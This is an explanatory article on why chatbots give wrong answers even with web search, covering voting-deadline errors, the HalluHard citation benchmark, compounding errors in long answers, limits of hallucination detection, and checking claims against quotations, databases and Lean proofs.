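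Some models learn from the start of training to look up facts, but most chatbots add web search to a model that learned its facts through ordinary training. In either case, finding a page does not guarantee a correct answer.

### Where the process can fail

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot for the last day to register by mail in their county, and the right answer is October 19. The chatbot searches the web, reads some of the results and writes an answer with a link. It can go wrong at several points:

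| Failure | What the chatbot does | Can a better model fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| The search finds nothing relevant | Gives the deadline for another county | It can search again or abstain, but it can't find a page that doesn't exist |
| The source is false | Repeats a wrong date from a website | Only if it finds a better source or has reason to doubt this one |
| It misreads the source | Gives the deadline for registering in person | Yes |
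| It adds something unsupported | Gives the right date, then makes up the office's opening hours | Yes |
| The citation doesn't back the claim | Gives the right date but links to a page without it | Yes, and software can check the link |

Better models make far fewer mistakes when the supplied text doesn't contain the answer. In August 2026, the industry analyst AIMultiple tested models with 204 trap questions about financial articles, each asking for a figure that wasn't in the text. With the relevant article in the middle of a long text, GPT-5.4 mini handled 33.8% of the traps correctly, Claude Opus 4.8 handled 76.5%, and GPT-5.5 handled all of them. Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, made no mistakes. This task is easier than searching the web, though, because a model that has the whole text can establish that the figure isn't there.

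False sources are harder to deal with. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, tested six popular chatbots for The Washington Post, using addresses in every US county. They analysed more than 3,000 guides and found frequent errors, often because a chatbot had cited a website with wrong information. The websites appeared to be partly AI-generated, so many of these errors may have started with another model.

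Voting rules are especially prone to this problem. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a research group that studies disinformation, explains that the rules differ between states and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. For many questions, there may be only one reliable page. ISD calls a topic with little reliable information a "data void". A false page on such a topic has few accurate ones to compete with, and ISD's earlier research found that people can influence chatbots by targeting these topics.

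NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots debunked false narratives about three quarters of the time. But a wrong registration deadline looks just like a right one, so it gives a model fewer clues that it is false than a propaganda story does.

### Voting questions before the 2026 midterms

The Dewey Square Group, a consulting firm, put real voters' questions to seven chatbots in a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. McQue (2026) reported on the study for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could mislead a voter, for example by making them miss a deadline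 or skip a required step.

Claude gave wrong or outdated information on voting questions one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. For Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones, so anyone who relied on them might have registered too late.

Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the research used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had checked answers from that interface against answers from the website and found them comparable.

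In the same study, accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. This suggests that many of the errors were avoidable, since other chatbots answered similar questions correctly with access to much the same web.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

A user who follows a link and finds a real, relevant page may assume that the answer is right. HalluHard tests whether the page supports the answer. Fan and colleagues compiled 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. They instruct the model being tested to cite a source for its factual claims. After each of its first two replies, another language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question.

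For law, research and medicine, a judging program samples five claims from each reply, looks for the cited source and reads its full text, including PDFs. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. The test measures faithfulness to the cited source, so even a true claim counts as a hallucination if its citation is wrong. For programming, the whole reply counts as a hallucination if it includes an invented package, function or argument.

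The table gives the percentage of claims, or of replies for programming, that counted as hallucinations.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| The same, with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| The same, with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

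Opus 4.5 with web search did best, and search halved its average hallucination rate. But with search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law and Opus slightly worse on programming.

On research questions, search nearly eliminated invented references. The share of Opus's claims that failed because of the reference itself fell from 38.6% to 7.0%. But even with search, the source didn't support 29.5% of Opus's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's.

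Fan and colleagues illustrate this with a claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper exists and is about SimpleQA, but the benchmark's questions must have answers that don't change over time. A reader who checked only that the paper exists would miss the mistake.

Part of the problem is technical. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results, so they could find the right paper but not read the details they were writing about. Better tools should fix this.

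Better models also help. Without search, the average rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 71.8% for the full-sized GPT-5 and 58.8% for GPT-5.2. More reasoning helps less reliably. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% without reasoning to 25.7% at the highest setting, but the medium setting did worse than the low one. Opus's rate barely changed between settings. Fan and colleagues point out that models write longer, more detailed answers when they reason more, giving them more chances to make mistakes.

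All these models date from 2025, so 30% probably overstates the rate for today's best models. Claude Fable 5's perfect score on AIMultiple's trap questions also suggests this, although those questions tested only whether a model would invent a missing figure. Writing a detailed legal or medical answer requires many more decisions about what a source supports.

Supplying the right document isn't enough either, because models can still make many mistakes when using it. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives separate scores for answering with web search and for keeping to a supplied text. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.8% with search and 69.0% on keeping to the text, while Opus 4.5 scored 73.2% and 62.1%. The two parts use different questions, so the scores don't prove that reading is harder than searching.

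### Why the SimpleQA score is so much higher

GPT-5 with search gets 95.1% on SimpleQA, but the best setup on HalluHard fails 30% of the time. Longer answers don't directly explain the gap, because HalluHard counts individual claims in three of its four subjects. A model that got 95% of those claims right would have a failure rate of about 5%, however many claims it made.

The claims on HalluHard are harder to get right than the answers on SimpleQA. Each SimpleQA question has one short, indisputable answer, which a web search can often find. Half of HalluHard's research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations, and a detailed answer can depend on information deep in the full text. The follow-up questions also make it harder because the model's earlier mistakes stay in its input. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first replies appeared again later. In the subjects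 that require citations, the hallucination rate rose as the conversation went on.

HalluHard also has stricter scoring than SimpleQA, which accepts a correct answer regardless of its source. HalluHard rejects a correct answer if the citation doesn't support it. Scores on SimpleQA also have little room left to improve, because an estimated 3% of its questions are faulty.

The SimpleQA score is therefore a better guide for someone who wants a single published fact, such as the year a museum opened, while HalluHard is much closer to the task of writing a legal memo with citations.

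### How errors add up in a long answer

If each claim in a document with n claims has a probability e of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is:

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% and 100 claims, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Reducing the error rate by a factor of ten allows a document about ten times as long for the same risk:

| Error rate per claim | 10 claims | 100 claims | 1,000 claims |
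|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

To have a 95% chance of writing a 100-claim report without an error, a model must get no more than about one claim in 2,000 wrong. If each claim had a 30% chance of failing HalluHard's test, a reply with ten claims would have only a 3% chance of passing in full.

Real errors aren't independent, as the repeated references on HalluHard show. Suppose each report makes 100 claims, and one report in ten contains ten errors while the rest contain none. The average error rate is still 1%, but more reports are error-free than if the errors were independent. The reports with errors have many more of them, and a reader can't tell which kind they have.

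Checking each claim can lower the error rate, but doing it by hand is slow. Two postgraduate students took around ten hours to extract and check just over 120 claims from ten HalluHard replies, because they had to understand the papers first. Fan and colleagues' judging program is faster, and its verdicts on whether a source supported a claim matched the students' 87.9% of the time, compared with 92.5% agreement between the students themselves.

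That is accurate enough to measure a hallucination rate of 30%, but it would be little help in finding the one unsupported claim in a report of 100 claims. A program that misjudged 12% of the claims would give about 12 wrong verdicts. At most one of these could be a missed error, so at least 11 would be false alarms.

### Can a program learn to detect hallucinations?

Karbasi and colleagues proved that learning to detect a model's hallucinations from correct statements alone is as hard as identifying the secret language in Gold's game, which is impossible for most collections of languages.

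The earlier example with powers of two shows why. The secret language is either all positive whole numbers, or the powers of two together with all the numbers up to some limit. A model that can output any positive whole number never hallucinates if the language contains them all, but sometimes does if there is a limit.

The opponent first reveals the numbers up to 10, and then only powers of two. The limit might be 10, so a detector that works must eventually conclude that the model hallucinates. Once it does, the opponent reveals 11 and returns to powers of two until the detector reaches that conclusion again. The opponent can repeat this with 12, 13 and every later number. Every whole number is then valid, so the model never made an error, but the detector reported hallucinations infinitely many times.

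Karbasi and colleagues proved that detection becomes possible for any countable list of languages if the detector receives labelled errors as well as correct statements. For example, if someone marks 12 as invalid, the secret language can't be the set of all whole numbers.

If every possible statement eventually appears with a label, the detector can use the first language on the list that agrees with all the labels so far. Any wrong language disagrees with the right one about at least one statement, so the detector rules it out once that statement's label has appeared. Eventually the detector reaches the right language and keeps it, because no label contradicts it.

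As with Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm, nobody can tell when the detector has made its last mistake. The result is also of little help with arbitrary facts such as birthdays.

Labelled errors are useful in practice, though. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* presents FaithJudge, a system from the company Vectara that uses a language model to check whether answers are faithful to retrieved text. Drawing on a varied set of hallucinations labelled by people substantially improves the system's detection.

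The theorem covers detectors that learn only from examples of correct statements. A detector can also consult an outside source, as HalluHard's judge does. It can then check a birthday without learning a pattern, but its verdict depends on the source and on whether it reads the source correctly.

### Quotations, database records and proofs

A language model that checks another model can also make mistakes. Ordinary software can check some narrower claims and give a much stronger guarantee.

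Software can compare a quotation with the source character by character, and block the answer if the quoted words don't appear there. An invented quotation then can't reach the user, however unreliable the model is.

This guarantees that the quoted words are in the source, but not that they are true. The sentence "Registration closes on October 19" might come from a page about the previous election. A quotation can also mislead if the model cuts it short. From a page containing the sentence "It is a myth that you can register on election day", a model could quote "you can register on election day" and pass the check. The software also can't check anything the model writes around the quotation.

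A database can provide a similar guarantee if the model only chooses the query and software copies the result into the answer. If the record for a county contains October 19, the voter sees October 19. The record may still be out of date, or the query may have retrieved the wrong one. Something may also exist even if the database has no matching record.

Developers have started to connect chatbots to reliable voting data. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes adding information from Democracy Works to ChatGPT. The organisation compiles registration rules, deadlines and voting locations with state and local officials, and monitors changes during the election period. Using this information should help with both false and outdated sources.

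But a chatbot with good data still has to use them properly. OpenAI and Anthropic have partnerships for election information, but Schaul and Duncan still found significant errors. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that wasn't on the ballot, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. The chatbots also failed to name the congressional district for an address 48% of the time. Without the district, a program can't look up the right list of House candidates.

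Mathematics offers the strongest guarantee. People or models can write theorems and proofs in a programming language called Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. A model may write a thousand faulty proofs before it finds a valid one, but the kernel rejects the faulty ones, so the errors waste time without making the accepted result less reliable.

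A system that answers only when Lean's kernel accepts a proof is sound in Imamura's sense, and a better model increases its coverage by finding more proofs. However, most questions people ask a chatbot have no formal version to prove. Lean can't establish a county's registration deadline unless someone supplies the date as an assumption.

Users also have to trust the kernel and check what the proof assumes. Lean lets authors add axioms or leave a placeholder for a missing step, but it can list every axiom a proof depends on, including the one the placeholder uses.

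It is harder to check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose a developer wants a proof that a payment program never lets an account balance fall below zero. A language model represents the balance and the withdrawal as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) and writes a theorem that the balance minus the withdrawal is always at least zero. Lean accepts a proof of this immediately, because its subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0.

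The theorem is true, but the program might still pay out €5 from an account that holds €3. The kernel can't catch this, because the proof is valid and the mistake is in the translation of the developer's request. Someone who understands both the request and Lean has to compare them. That person can skip the proof, however long it is, but has to read the statement and every definition it uses.
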